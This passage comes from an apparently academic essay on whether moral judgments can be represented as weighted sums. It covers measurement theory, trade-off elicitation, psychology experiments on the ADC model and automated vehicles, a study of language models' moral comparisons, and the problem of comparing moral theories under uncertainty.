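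f′ = αf + β₁ and g′ = αg + β₂, with α > 0

The factor α is the same for both components, so it cancels when we divide a difference on one by a difference on the other. For example, the ratio

[f(kept) − f(broken)] / [g(4) − g(2)]

is the same on every permissible scale. It measures how much keeping the rule is worth compared with saving two more people. Such exchange rates pass the test of invariance, and the component scales have the common unit that a weighted sum needs.

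The total carries less information than its parts. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that raising a constant such as e to the power of each total turns the sum into a product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The dispute between arithmetic and geometric means also disappears once the scales come from the ordering, because multiplying positive numbers ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms. So finding a sum that fits Ana's ranking does not show that moral considerations themselves add up.

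Ana's nine rankings do not satisfy solvability, and they only partly determine the exchange rate between rule-keeping and survivors. If each step in rule-keeping is worth 1, each extra survivor could be worth any amount between 1 and 2 without changing her order. This range is still informative, because a programmer who makes an extra survivor worth half a step, or three steps, has got Ana's view wrong. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when a finite set of comparisons fixes the scales completely.

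For finite lists of options, double cancellation is one of an endless series of increasingly complicated conditions, and no fixed number of them is enough for lists of every size. In practice, a computer can skip the conditions by turning each judgment that one option is better into an inequality between sums. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, then finds numbers that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. If none exist, the analyst can look for numbers that violate as few judgments as possible, or ask the person to reconsider.

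None of this justifies scores whose components were rated one at a time. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks Dyer whether independence is enough to make a value function additive. Dyer says it is, but adds that anyone who defines the component scales separately, without explicit trade-offs, implicitly assumes that those scales measure strength of preference. Pflanzer and colleagues rated their components separately, since their 3 and 5 for outcomes did not come from comparing survivors with obedience.

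### Asking for trade-offs

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the classic textbook on such choices, Keeney and Raiffa (1976) take the central question to be how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement in another. Suppose an analyst asks Ana this question about a larger building with a hundred people inside.

If the robot amputates with consent and saves ten people, Ana says it would have to save 14 without consent for the result to be exactly as good. She also judges saving 14 with consent exactly as good as saving 19 without, and saving 19 with consent exactly as good as saving 25 without.

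In each answer, Ana equates a gain in survivors with the victim's consent, so the steps from 10 to 14, from 14 to 19 and from 19 to 25 have equal value, although they add four, five and six lives. If the value of consent is the unit, saving 10, 14, 19 and 25 people scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. To score the numbers in between, the analyst would need Ana to compare survivors with something that matters less than consent, such as a white lie.

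Next the analyst asks Ana about obedience, which Pflanzer and colleagues count as part of the robot's character. How many must the robot save while disobeying for that to be exactly as good as obeying and saving ten? Ana says 19, so obedience is worth two units.

To get weights, the analyst has to fix the ends of each scale. If obedience, consent and the range from 10 to 25 survivors each run from 0 to 1, their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 3, or about 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5. A programmer who enters 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on those scales makes consent worth three quarters of the whole outcome range, or 2.25 units. Starting from ten survivors, that is more than nine extra lives. Ana asked for four, so the programmer's weights misrepresent her view even if she is wrong about consent.

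The analyst never asked Ana whether character is more important than outcomes. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that setting weights by asking that question is a common but critical mistake.

To choose between a few options, Ana could use even swaps, a shortcut that needs no formula. Suppose she thinks that in the original rescue, disobeying and saving four is exactly as good as obeying and saving three. She can then replace Scenario 3 with an imaginary option in which the robot obeys and saves three, and compare that with Scenario 2, in which it obeys and saves two. The imaginary option has a better outcome and is equal on everything else, so it dominates Scenario 2, and Scenario 3 is better than Scenario 2 as well. But Ana would have to answer new questions for each rescue, so the method doesn't work for a robot that has to act alone.

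Analysts have asked people such questions about matters of life and death. In *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) built a utility function over eleven attributes of energy policy, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated, and printed the dialogue that produced it.

The method is demanding, though, and Bouyssou and Pirlot think analysts seldom use it in its pure form. It relies on judgments that two options are exactly equal, which people make less firmly than judgments that one is better. Many of the options are imaginary, and biases can distort the answers. Errors also carry forward. If Ana's first answer should have been 16, the second question started from the wrong point, and every later point on the scale is wrong too.

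### Where the ordering comes from

The theorem turns an ordering into weights, so it shifts the question from who chose the weights to where the ordering came from.

The ordering might come from one person's considered judgments, as with Ana. The weights then contain real information, but it is about her. Quite different weights could represent someone else's judgments just as accurately, and the theorem gives no way to choose between the two sets.

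Even one person may not have a complete ordering. Ana might be sure that saving 12 people is too few to justify amputating without consent and that saving 30 is plenty, yet find no number in between that makes amputating and not amputating equally good. If that is because some values have no common scale, she could answer further questions only by making something up.

The standard theorem also requires her to rank every combination of levels, including some that may not make sense, such as the best possible character paired with the cruellest possible deed. A virtue ethicist could say that no such act exists, because a person of perfect character wouldn't do it. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that results for incomplete sets of combinations are hard to obtain when the levels are finely graded. Finite lists avoid this difficulty, but they usually leave the exchange rates less precise.

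Basing the score on a population's judgments would make it less personal, but a population may have no single ordering. Even if every citizen's ranking fits a weighted sum, majority voting among citizens can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, just as majority voting among criteria can. No score can represent such a cycle. An analyst could instead average the citizens' trade-offs, but the resulting ordering might be one that no citizen holds, and the analyst would also have to justify the choice of average.

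The most ambitious possibility is that some acts are better than others, whatever anyone thinks, and that this true ordering meets the theorem's conditions. There would then be true exchange rates, and a whole society could be wrong about them. But the theorem gives no reason to believe that such an ordering exists or that it is additive. The ordering violates the Archimedean condition if absolutists are right, and independence if courage makes a murderer worse. Anyone trying to discover it would presumably have to begin with their own judgments about cases.

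### Whether a summary can justify anything

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe this kind of measurement as recoding observations in terms of familiar mathematical structures. The description fits the moral case. Ana's number for consent records her answers, so the resulting score can't be why an option is good. If someone asks her why saving 14 people without consent is as good as saving ten with it, she can't reply that consent is worth one unit, because the analyst derived the unit from that same judgment. Her reasons, if she has any, concern what amputating somebody without asking does to them.

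We also assign weights by comparing objects on a balance and choosing numbers that fit the results, and we then explain why one side goes down by saying that the object on it is heavier. That explanation is a good one because mass matters beyond the balance, for instance in how hard an object is to push. A moral score would need something similar, such as an argument that consent and survival each contribute a separate amount of goodness. Fitting a sum to an ordering doesn't show that they do, since a product fits the ordering equally well.

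A better defence of the score is that a summary of some cases can guide others. With five grades on each of three components, there are 125 possible options and 7,750 pairs to compare. An additive score uses 15 component values, but four can be chosen freely to set a zero for each component and a common unit. The other eleven determine how all the pairs compare, and nobody will ever have considered most of those pairs. If Ana trusts her judgment in simple cases and has good reason to think her view is additive, the sum gives her a reason to prefer one complicated option to another. That reason is only as strong as her earlier judgments and the assumption that the same pattern continues.

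Sometimes the earlier judgments do not settle the new case. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with five rods. Two sets of lengths agree with every comparison made so far, but in one set a certain pair of rods laid end to end exactly matches another pair, and in the other set the first pair is longer. Ana's nine rankings have the same limitation. Suppose that lying to the victim as well as overriding a refusal is one further step down, equal to the others. Doing both to save four is then better than keeping the rule and saving two only if the two extra survivors outweigh three steps. Her rankings allow each survivor to be worth 1.2 steps, which is too little, or 1.8, which is enough.

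When the earlier answers do settle a new comparison, the analyst can test the summary by asking about that comparison. Ana's answers about the larger building imply that disobeying with consent and saving 14 is exactly as good as obeying without consent and saving ten, because each option has two units. Suppose she instead says that the disobedient robot would have to save 18 for the options to be equally good. She may decide that this answer was hasty and accept 14, in which case she has used the sum to correct one of her judgments to fit the others. Or she may notice that she misjudged one of the earlier trade-offs, and revise the weights. If she stands by all her answers, she is in Ben's position, and no weighted sum of these components represents what she thinks.

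## Whether people's moral judgments fit a weighted sum

Psychologists have asked people to judge cases similar to Ana's and Ben's. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story in which the agent's character, the deed and the outcome can each be good or bad, then rate how acceptable the agent's conduct is. If people judge by a weighted sum, a good outcome should raise the rating by the same amount regardless of the agent's character or deed. That amount would be the weight people give to the outcome, and the weights for character and deed would be defined in the same way.

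### Experiments with the ADC model

Dubljević and colleagues ran the first direct test of the ADC model. In one of their stories, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies. The suspicion turns out to be a false alarm, or he has syphilis and his wife has the first symptoms. In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online read all eight versions and rated each from 1 to 10.

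Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.44 points on average, loyalty by 1.86 and the good outcome by 0.55. The components also interacted. Honesty, for example, raised a loyal man's rating by about 1.2 points more than an unfaithful man's. But adding interactions between pairs of components to the statistical model only raised the share of variance between versions that it explained from 53.3 to 54.3 per cent. A plain sum did almost as well, although both models left nearly half of that variance unexplained.

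*Morality on the road* (2025) reports a test on everyday driving with 274 philosophers who had at least a master's degree and knew the moral theories. The researchers had excluded another 32 people who gave the same answer to every item on a scale. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man who is kind or resentful towards a stray dog is driving his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident. Combining these options gives eight versions of each story, and every philosopher rated one version of each from 1 to 10.

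All three components affected the ratings in the expected direction. The study measures each effect by the share of variance in the ratings it accounts for, counting 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. The effect was 0.098 for the deed, 0.051 for the agent and 0.038 for the consequences. The interaction between agent and story was larger than any of these, at 0.132, so how much the agent's character mattered depended heavily on which story the philosophers read.

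Character's larger effect in the school story might mean that people weight character differently from story to story. A constant weight could also produce this difference, because abusing a child is much worse than resenting a stray dog. The statistical model cannot separate the two explanations, because it codes both kinds of bad character as −1. The three components and the participants' preferred theories also explained only about 8 per cent of the variance in ratings of the pet story, against 49 per cent for the school story. When the researchers analysed the school story alone, the effect was 0.15 for character, 0.12 for rules and 0.04 for consequences. Whether character or rules had the largest effect therefore depended on whether the pet story was in the data.

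The researchers had expected virtue ethicists to give more weight to character, deontologists to the deed and utilitarians to consequences. They found no such difference, and suggest that there may be a universal core of moral evaluation in traffic. That conclusion seems premature. The questionnaire that sorted participants by theory had a reliability of 0.635, below the usual minimum of 0.7, and random error in the sorting makes real differences harder to find. The groups also look odd, because the 159 people classed as virtue ethicists agreed more strongly with the utilitarian statements than the 78 classed as utilitarians did (5.93 to 5.53 out of 7), and more strongly with the deontological statements than the 37 classed as deontologists did (5.47 to 5.15). Many of them may have agreed with most statements. The researchers also tried to estimate separate weights for each participant, but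 each person gave only two ratings, which is too few to determine three weights.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, used a larger sample and a more reliable questionnaire, and again found that people's preferred theory made no detectable difference to the effect of any component. They analysed responses from 457 professional ethicists, and suggest that ordinary traffic may not bring the theories into conflict. In their second experiment of 2018, which included a story about a hijacked plane, Dubljević and colleagues did find that people's preferences partly changed the effects of character and consequences.

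About half of the ethicists read the traffic stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos. The table compares their judgments with those from the earlier experiments. Each number is the difference between the average rating for the good version of a component and the average for the bad version. The last column, added here, shows which rescue would score higher if a programmer used the three numbers as weights. Scenario 2, in which the robot obeys and saves two, scores higher if character has more than twice the weight of outcomes. Otherwise, Scenario 3, in which the robot disobeys and saves four, scores higher.

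| Experiment | Character | Deed | Outcome | Higher-scoring rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis story in writing, 525 online participants | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 | Scenario 2 |
| Traffic stories in writing, 274 philosophers | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 | Scenario 3, narrowly |
| Traffic stories in writing, 231 ethicists | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 | Scenario 3 |
| Traffic stories on video, 226 ethicists | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 | Scenario 2 |

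(The 2.07 is calculated from the study's test statistics.)

A sensible programmer would not use these numbers for a rescue robot. The outcome weight in the first row, for instance, comes from comparing a false alarm with a curable disease, and two deaths are much worse than a curable disease. But Pflanzer and colleagues wanted the robot's weights to match the ones people use, and the table suggests that people have no weights independent of the particular story and how it is told.

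### Interactions that a new scale removes

The philosophers in the traffic study gave good drivers more credit for a good outcome than bad drivers. These were the average ratings:

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Gain from a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad driver | 3.400 | 4.161 | 0.76 |
| Good driver | 5.094 | 7.169 | 2.08 |

If a good outcome always added the same amount, the two gains would be equal. This looks like evidence against a weighted sum, but it assumes that a step from 3 to 4 on the response scale means as much as a step from 6 to 7. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in 1978 that some interactions disappear when the responses are re-scored in a way that preserves their order. Suppose we replace each average x with −1/x. Higher ratings still get higher numbers, but the table becomes:

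| | Bad outcome | Good outcome | Gain from a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad driver | −0.294 | −0.240 | 0.054 |
| Good driver | −0.196 | −0.139 | 0.057 |

The gains are now almost equal, so this interaction alone does not refute additivity. This calculation is new here, not taken from the study, and is only an illustration. A proper reanalysis would re-score every participant's answer, not just the averages.

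The same scale also has to work for every pair of components. Obeying the traffic rule raised a bad driver's rating from 2.873 to 4.669, a gain of 1.80, and a good driver's from 4.590 to 7.768, a gain of 3.18. Replacing x with −1/x overcorrects, giving the bad driver the larger gain, 0.134 against 0.089. But other scales would remove both interactions. If we rank all eight averages from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest), then for either driver a good outcome adds 1 and obeying the rule adds 4.

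Such a scale exists for any table with two rows and two columns in which each component always moves the rating in the same direction, because we can make the gains equal by stretching or shrinking one gap between neighbouring ratings. An experiment with only a good and a bad version of each component would therefore have missed somebody like Ben, whose ranking conflicts with every weighted sum. We needed three grades of rule-keeping and three numbers of survivors to find the conflict.

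Re-scoring that keeps the ratings in the same order cannot remove an interaction in which a factor raises some ratings and lowers others. If courage makes a rescuer better and a murderer worse, it will do so on any such scale. Dubljević and colleagues found no such reversal in the syphilis story. Loyalty and honesty raised the rating in every combination, and a good outcome raised it in every combination except one, where it had no clear effect.

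A component that matters in one case but makes no difference in another is also a problem for a weighted sum, because rescaling ratings while preserving their order cannot make equal ratings unequal. In their workplace experiment, Sattler and colleagues found that the agent and the consequences affected judgments of a good deed but did not appear to affect judgments of a bad one. If the effects for the bad deed were exactly zero, no weighted sum would fit. But failing to detect an effect does not show that it is zero, and participants who have already given a bad deed one of the lowest ratings have little room to go lower.

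Cecchini and colleagues found that ethicists' ratings of obedient and rule-breaking drivers reversed with the medium. Those who watched the videos gave drivers who obeyed the rule 4.94 on average and drivers who broke it 3.28. Those who read the same stories gave obedient drivers 3.79 and rule-breakers 5.17. The researchers suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor, or imagined circumstances that justified them. Because the reversal depends on the medium and not on the driver's character or the outcome, it does not show that judgments depart from a weighted sum of the three components. But it does make a weight for rules hard to estimate, because even the sign of that weight depended on whether people read or watched.

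### Choosing for a vehicle

A programmer could also ask people to choose between whole options and work out which weights best predict their choices. Gros, Kester and colleagues did this for automated vehicles in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025). They recruited 89 people, mostly students, at a Dutch university and analysed the choices of 87. Each participant was asked 24 times to choose between two actions a vehicle could take in an emergency, and could choose neither.

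The options differed on six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, how far the victim was responsible for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already had, whether the vehicle broke the law, and damage to the environment. Each attribute had four levels. The statistical model gives each level a number, adds the numbers for an option to get its utility U, and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. Leaving aside the option of choosing neither, the probability of choosing A over B is

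P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

Two equally good options each have a probability of 0.5, and a larger advantage makes a choice more nearly certain.

The vehicle uses a weighted sum for only some choices. Gros and colleagues divided physical harm into a low group (no injury or a minor one) and a high group (serious injury or death). If the options are in different groups, the vehicle picks the less harmful one regardless of the other attributes, a rule known as lexical priority. The main experiment did not test this rule, because participants never had to choose between options from different groups. The rule is based on a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm dominated the choices.

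Within each group, the model estimated a separate set of weights. Some of the published figures are:

| | Serious injury or death at stake | At most minor injury at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not responsible for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Severe breach of the law by the vehicle | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Harming someone who was not responsible counted about as much as a severe breach of the law when lives were at stake, but only about three quarters as much when they were not. The relative weight of these two components therefore depended on a third, whereas a single weighted sum would keep it fixed.

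The weights give a stranger result when applied to choices. When lives are at stake, a serious injury has a weight of 0.455 and a death −0.697, while a severe breach of the law lowers utility by 1.87. Suppose the vehicle can either seriously injure somebody while severely breaking the law, or kill somebody while driving legally, with everything else equal. The first option has a utility of 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.42 and the second has −0.70. The model predicts that people would choose the death about two times in three, and a vehicle that maximised this utility would choose it every time.

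The participants probably did not want this. When Gros and colleagues asked which attributes should always count, everybody named physical harm but only 13 per cent named legality. The estimates may be wrong, since many were so strongly correlated that the data could not separate them well. The researchers removed some of the overlapping terms before testing the model on choices that had not been used to fit it. It predicted 63.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

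Participants also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a single set of weights may describe few of them. Gros and colleagues did not test for interactions between attributes, but some participants described one, saying that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child.

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit had already estimated the weights of moral reasons from verdicts in a 2024 paper, which *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cites. They used metaheuristics, which are general-purpose methods of searching for good solutions. A reason, like an attribute, may count for more in one case than in another, so starting from reasons does not avoid the problem.

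### Two acts by one person

Language models can answer thousands of moral comparisons, which makes it easier to test a rule of combination in detail. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, with each person described by a single act. They used these choices to give 229 acts Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss, as in chess. The models then compared people described by two acts each, and 160 of these descriptions received ratings in the same way. The models made 29,134 choices in all.

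If a model simply adds, its rating of a person who did two acts should follow from the sum of its ratings of those acts. On average this sum explained 73 per cent of the variance, but the exceptions were systematic. People who combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as rescuing a stranger from a fire and punching a friend in an argument, received higher ratings than people with two minor virtues. They averaged 1,098 against 1,063, although the sums for the single acts were almost identical (2,119 and 2,120). All ten models showed this preference, but it was small, since a lead of 35 Elo points corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons.

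The preference for an extreme virtue with a minor wrong over two minor virtues remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the straight line between the sum and the person's rating with a flexible curve. Re-scoring the total therefore does not remove the preference, but re-scoring the acts might. If an extreme virtue is worth 4, a minor virtue 1, a minor wrong −1 and an extreme wrong −4, the first pair totals 3 and the second totals 2, so a plain sum gives the observed order. The same sum also reproduces a pattern among the worse descriptions, where two minor wrongs (−2) are rated above an extreme wrong with a minor virtue (−3).

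The experiment therefore shows that scores measured one act at a time do not add up correctly, though it leaves open whether other scores would. Composite moral scores have the same problem if their designers rate each component separately.

It is also uncertain what the models were asked. *Every Act Has Its Price*, an earlier anonymous draft of the study, has the same main figures but describes the question as whom to save, not who is morally better. These questions differ, because someone might think a thief is a worse person than his neighbour and still refuse to let that decide which of them to rescue.

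The evidence about people is more limited. Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 participants to make ten of the comparisons. When one person in a comparison had a much higher sum, 91 per cent of the participants' answers matched the models'. When the sums were nearly equal and one person had an extreme virtue, 62 per cent matched, which is compatible with an even split given so few participants.

Earlier psychologists had found other ways in which moral judgments depart from adding. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Birnbaum and Dwight Riskey in the 1970s, in which a person's worst deed dominated how they were judged and good deeds made up for it only partly. They also cite evidence that people average a person's traits. If someone has rescued a stranger from a fire, learning that they also returned a lost wallet raises the total but lowers the average. This distinction makes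 no difference to the ADC formula, which always combines three ratings with weights that sum to one and so already produces an average. It would matter for a robot that totals its good and bad acts over a day.

### The additive fallacy

Philosophers also test whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. In a pair of cases by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another man goes to the bathroom with the same plan, finds his cousin already drowning by accident, and watches him die. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

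Shelly Kagan argued in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that this kind of inference assumes that each factor makes the same difference in every case, as it would if the moral status of an act were a sum. Self-defence is one of his examples of how the assumption can fail. Many people think that killing is usually much worse than letting die. But if a murderous attacker is coming at you, it seems to matter little whether you kill him or merely let him die when you could have saved him. An additive score that takes off three points for killing must take them off here too. A different rule could multiply the three points by zero in self-defence and by one elsewhere. Comparing killing with letting die in one kind of case therefore can't, on its own, show how much the difference matters in general.

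The same warning applies to the ADC experiments, which compare stories that differ in one component. The 4.44 points for honesty in the syphilis story measure what honesty adds when a husband might infect his wife. Being honest with a murderer about where his victim is hiding might add nothing or make the act worse.

Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to her, but then discover that she stole it from the library. Having borrowed it from her is no longer a reason to give it back to her. If Dancy is right, even the sign of a fixed weight can be wrong in some situations.

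Defenders of a sum can answer by describing the components more specifically. They could replace "borrowing a book", which is not always a reason to return it to the lender, with "borrowing a book from its rightful owner", which might be. Likewise, "killing" could become "killing somebody who is not attacking you". This works well when the new description names what mattered all along. But if every awkward case leads to another exception, people are making the moral judgments when they write the descriptions, before any weight is applied. If a programmer gave every complete situation its own component, a sum would fit any consistent ranking but provide no guidance on a new case.

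The alternative is to keep the components and give up the plain sum. The philosophers' ratings of drivers fit the following formula exactly, if A and C are 1 for a good driver or outcome and 0 for a bad one:

rating = 3.40 + 1.69A + 0.76C + 1.31AC

The last term is the extra credit for a good outcome brought about by a good driver. This formula has no single weight for outcomes, since a good outcome is worth 0.76, or 2.08 if the driver is good. Adding components also quickly increases the number of weights that somebody would have to estimate or defend. Three yes-or-no components need up to seven weights, and six need up to 63.

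Dancy would probably doubt that any such formula captures morality, however many terms it has. Selim Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) objects that if no rule describes when a feature is a reason, and no rule describes how reasons combine, it becomes unclear what it means to call something a reason. Even if Berker is right, a rule for combining reasons need not be a sum.

### From people's weights to the right ones

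These experiments suggest that the public has no stable weights for a robot to copy. Even stable weights would not determine how the robot ought to act.

Most of the experiments asked people to judge somebody, while a robot has to choose what to do. Participants rated a driver's conduct more harshly if the driver was an abusive parent. That may be a reasonable response to a person, but it doesn't help a self-driving car decide whether to stop at a yellow light. Participants also knew how each story ended, whereas a car, like the rescue robot, has to choose before it knows the outcome. *Morality on the road* notes that knowing the ending invites moral luck, in which people judge the same risky decision more severely because it happened to turn out badly.

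People with different moral theories can agree and still be wrong. They are unlikely to make the same mistake for different reasons, but they can share a bias that has nothing to do with their theories. In the 2026 study, ethicists judged alike whichever theory they preferred, yet those who read the stories found breaking a traffic rule more acceptable than obeying it, and those who watched them found the opposite. The two groups were judging the same conduct, so at least one of them was wrong.

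When lives were at stake in the vehicle experiment, participants tended to protect people who had not yet had a full life, and the model included a weight for this preference. But many participants questioned whether it was right to use age in this way, and Gros and colleagues mention that German law prohibits it. A programmer could keep the weight because it predicts what people choose, or set it to zero because of what they think on reflection. The data don't settle which to do, so the programmer needs an argument about whether a younger person has a stronger claim to be saved.

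## Weights read as degrees of belief in moral theories

A programmer who cannot settle moral arguments of this kind could use the weights to record how likely she thinks each theory is to be right. Suppose she finds consequentialism slightly more convincing than its rivals and sets the weights for character, deed and outcomes at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. By 0.4 she may mean that there is a 40 per cent chance that consequentialists are right and outcomes are all that matters, rather than that outcomes make up 40 per cent of morality.

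A pluralist, who holds that character, rules and outcomes all matter, uses the weights as exchange rates between them. Someone torn between three rival theories can use the same formula, but her weights are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. She believes that at most one of the theories is true, and she adds up the weighted ratings because she has to act before she knows which.

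Reading the weights as credences partly answers the complaint that nobody could be wrong about them. If a philosopher finds a mistake in an argument for utilitarianism, anybody who relied on that argument should become less confident in the theory, so a programmer who relied on it and leaves wC unchanged has made an error.

Overlap between the ratings also becomes less of a problem. A deontologist may think that rescuing people is a duty, so both D and C rise with the number of survivors. A pluralist who adds D and C would then count the survivors twice, but for somebody uncertain between the two theories, the overlap just means that survivors matter whichever is true.

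### What credences leave open

The usual rule for acting on such doubts is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, as Takeshita and colleagues did when they combined their three models. The rule treats how strongly each theory favours an option as expected utility theory treats the utility of a possible outcome. For an option x,

EC(x) = pA·A(x) + pD·D(x) + pC·C(x)

where pA, pD and pC are the credences in virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

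*Moral Uncertainty* supports the rule with the case of a diner who is unsure whether animals have rights. She thinks they probably don't, in which case ordering the chicken would be slightly better than not ordering it. But if they do, ordering it would be seriously wrong. With invented numbers, a 0.6 chance of gaining 1 and a 0.4 chance of losing 20 give an expected loss of 7.4, so she should choose something else.

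This calculation works only if the 1 and the 20 are in the same unit. Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued in 2015 that moral theories share no such unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method leaves the unit of each theory's scale arbitrary, so calling one theory's unit larger than another's is meaningless. The problem of how to compare what is at stake according to different theories is called intertheoretic comparison.

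If kA and kC convert the two theories' ratings into a common unit, then

wA : wC = pA·kA : pC·kC

Weights of 0.6 for character and 0.2 for outcomes could come from equal credences, with a unit of character three times as large as a unit of outcomes. They could also come from credences of 0.1 for character and 0.3 for outcomes, with a unit of character nine times as large. A programmer who knows how likely each theory is must therefore also know how their units compare before setting the weights. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice Worthiness?* (2018), therefore defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness only for theories that have interval scales and are comparable with each other.

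Brian Hedden showed in 2016 how much can depend on the conversion between theories' units. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarians favour it, because total happiness doubles, and average utilitarians oppose it. If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, the rule recommends the policy unless the chance that total utilitarianism is true is below about one in 12 billion. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that if the units are set so that the two theories agree on the stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, rather than in a world of one person as in Hedden's example, average utilitarianism decides almost every real choice.

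Hedden concludes that the problem has no solution. *Moral Uncertainty* replies that lopsided stakes alone don't indicate an error. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility outweighed everything else in the decision, but that was no reason to think the end of the world less bad. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to equate a unit of average happiness with a unit of total happiness, and Hedden's figure depends on doing so.

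### Cases on which the theories agree

Nissan-Rozen's argument seems to prove too much, because some comparisons between moral views are easy. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals' happiness counts, it would be odd to deny that saving a human life matters equally on both views. Everyone also understands a speaker who says that James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong while Jane thinks it is an abomination.

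Jacob Ross (2006) and Andrew Sepielli (2009) suggested that if two theories agree on the difference between one pair of options, that difference can serve as the common unit. But it is hard to tell when they agree. Sepielli's test was whether the theories give the same ratio between differences, and *Moral Uncertainty* shows that this test leads to contradictions.

Its example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each nine more years. Both theories imply that saving two such people is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one can be used to compare their scales. A utilitarian values it at 25 − 16 = 9. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each lifetime values it at √25 − √16 = 1. Treating these two values as equal makes one prioritarian unit worth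 nine utilitarian units.

If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, saving two is still twice as good as saving one on both theories. The utilitarian value of saving one is again 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is now worth about 16.5 utilitarian units, which the book rounds to 18. Neither theory gives a reason to use the 16-year-olds rather than the 64-year-olds as the standard.

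A third theory can sometimes supply an exchange rate between two others. Someone may be unsure whether only pleasure has value, only artistic and scientific achievement does, or both do, but be certain how the two would trade off if both had value. It seems reasonable for her to use that trade-off as the exchange rate between the two simpler theories. A composite moral score could get its exchange rates in the same way, from the weights a pluralist would give to character, rules and outcomes. But this doesn't help a programmer who turned to credences because she couldn't find those weights, since the method requires them.

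### One scale for all theories

*Moral Uncertainty* proposes that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, comparable to mass. Some philosophers think that each object has a mass of its own, so it makes sense to say that everything in the universe could have been twice as massive. Others think that facts about mass are only facts about which objects are heavier than others and by what ratio. The book takes the first view of choiceworthiness. If each option has a definite amount of it, different moral theories are claims about the same quantity, so they already share a scale.

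Two theories could then give the same rankings and ratios even though one makes everything matter twice as much. The book calls that theory an amplified version of the other. Suppose Sophie used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than a stranger's, and now thinks that everybody's matters equally. She may have decided that family ties never added any value, in which case her family matters less than she thought. Or she may have come to regard everybody as family, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. She would act the same way in either case if she were certain of her new view, but if she still has doubts, the second view counts for more because its stakes are higher.

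Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this only moves the arbitrariness. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support every amplified version equally, so they give no reason to believe one version more than another. Yet how credence is divided among the versions can change which act is recommended. Suppose a robot's programmer has a credence of 0.5 in a deontological theory on which overriding a victim's refusal is 6 units worse than respecting it. Her other 0.5 is in consequentialism, but she is unsure whether the two extra lives saved by overriding are worth 2 units or 20. If she divides that half equally between the two versions, overriding has an expected gain of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.5 and an expected loss of 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the robot should override. If she instead gives 0.49 to the 2-unit version and 0.01 to the 20-unit version, the expected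 gain falls to 1.18 and the robot should respect the refusal.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think we can judge amplified versions of a moral theory by intuition and argument, the usual methods of ethics. They find it clearly implausible, for instance, that an extra year of life is a million times as valuable if prioritarianism is true as if utilitarianism is true. This rules out some extreme weights, but a factor of ten may be enough to reverse a decision, as it was in the earlier example, and intuitions about amplification are hardly that precise.

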